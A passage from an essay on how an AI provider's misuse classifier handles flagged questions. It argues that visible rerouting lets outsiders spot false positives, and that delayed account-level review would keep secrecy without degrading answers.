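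Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. People noticed within a day that Fable 5 was rerouting "What is protein?" because the interface showed it. If they had only seen a slightly worse answer, they would probably have blamed the model, and Anthropic would have received no complaint to learn from. Outsiders also couldn't have checked the claim that there were very few false positives.

Delayed review would have kept most of the secrecy without degrading anyone's answers. The user gets the full answer and doesn't learn whether the classifier fired, and a reviewer later looks for a pattern across the account. This is too slow when a single answer could be dangerous. But building a frontier model takes a long time and many answers, so Anthropic would usually have had time to investigate before acting.
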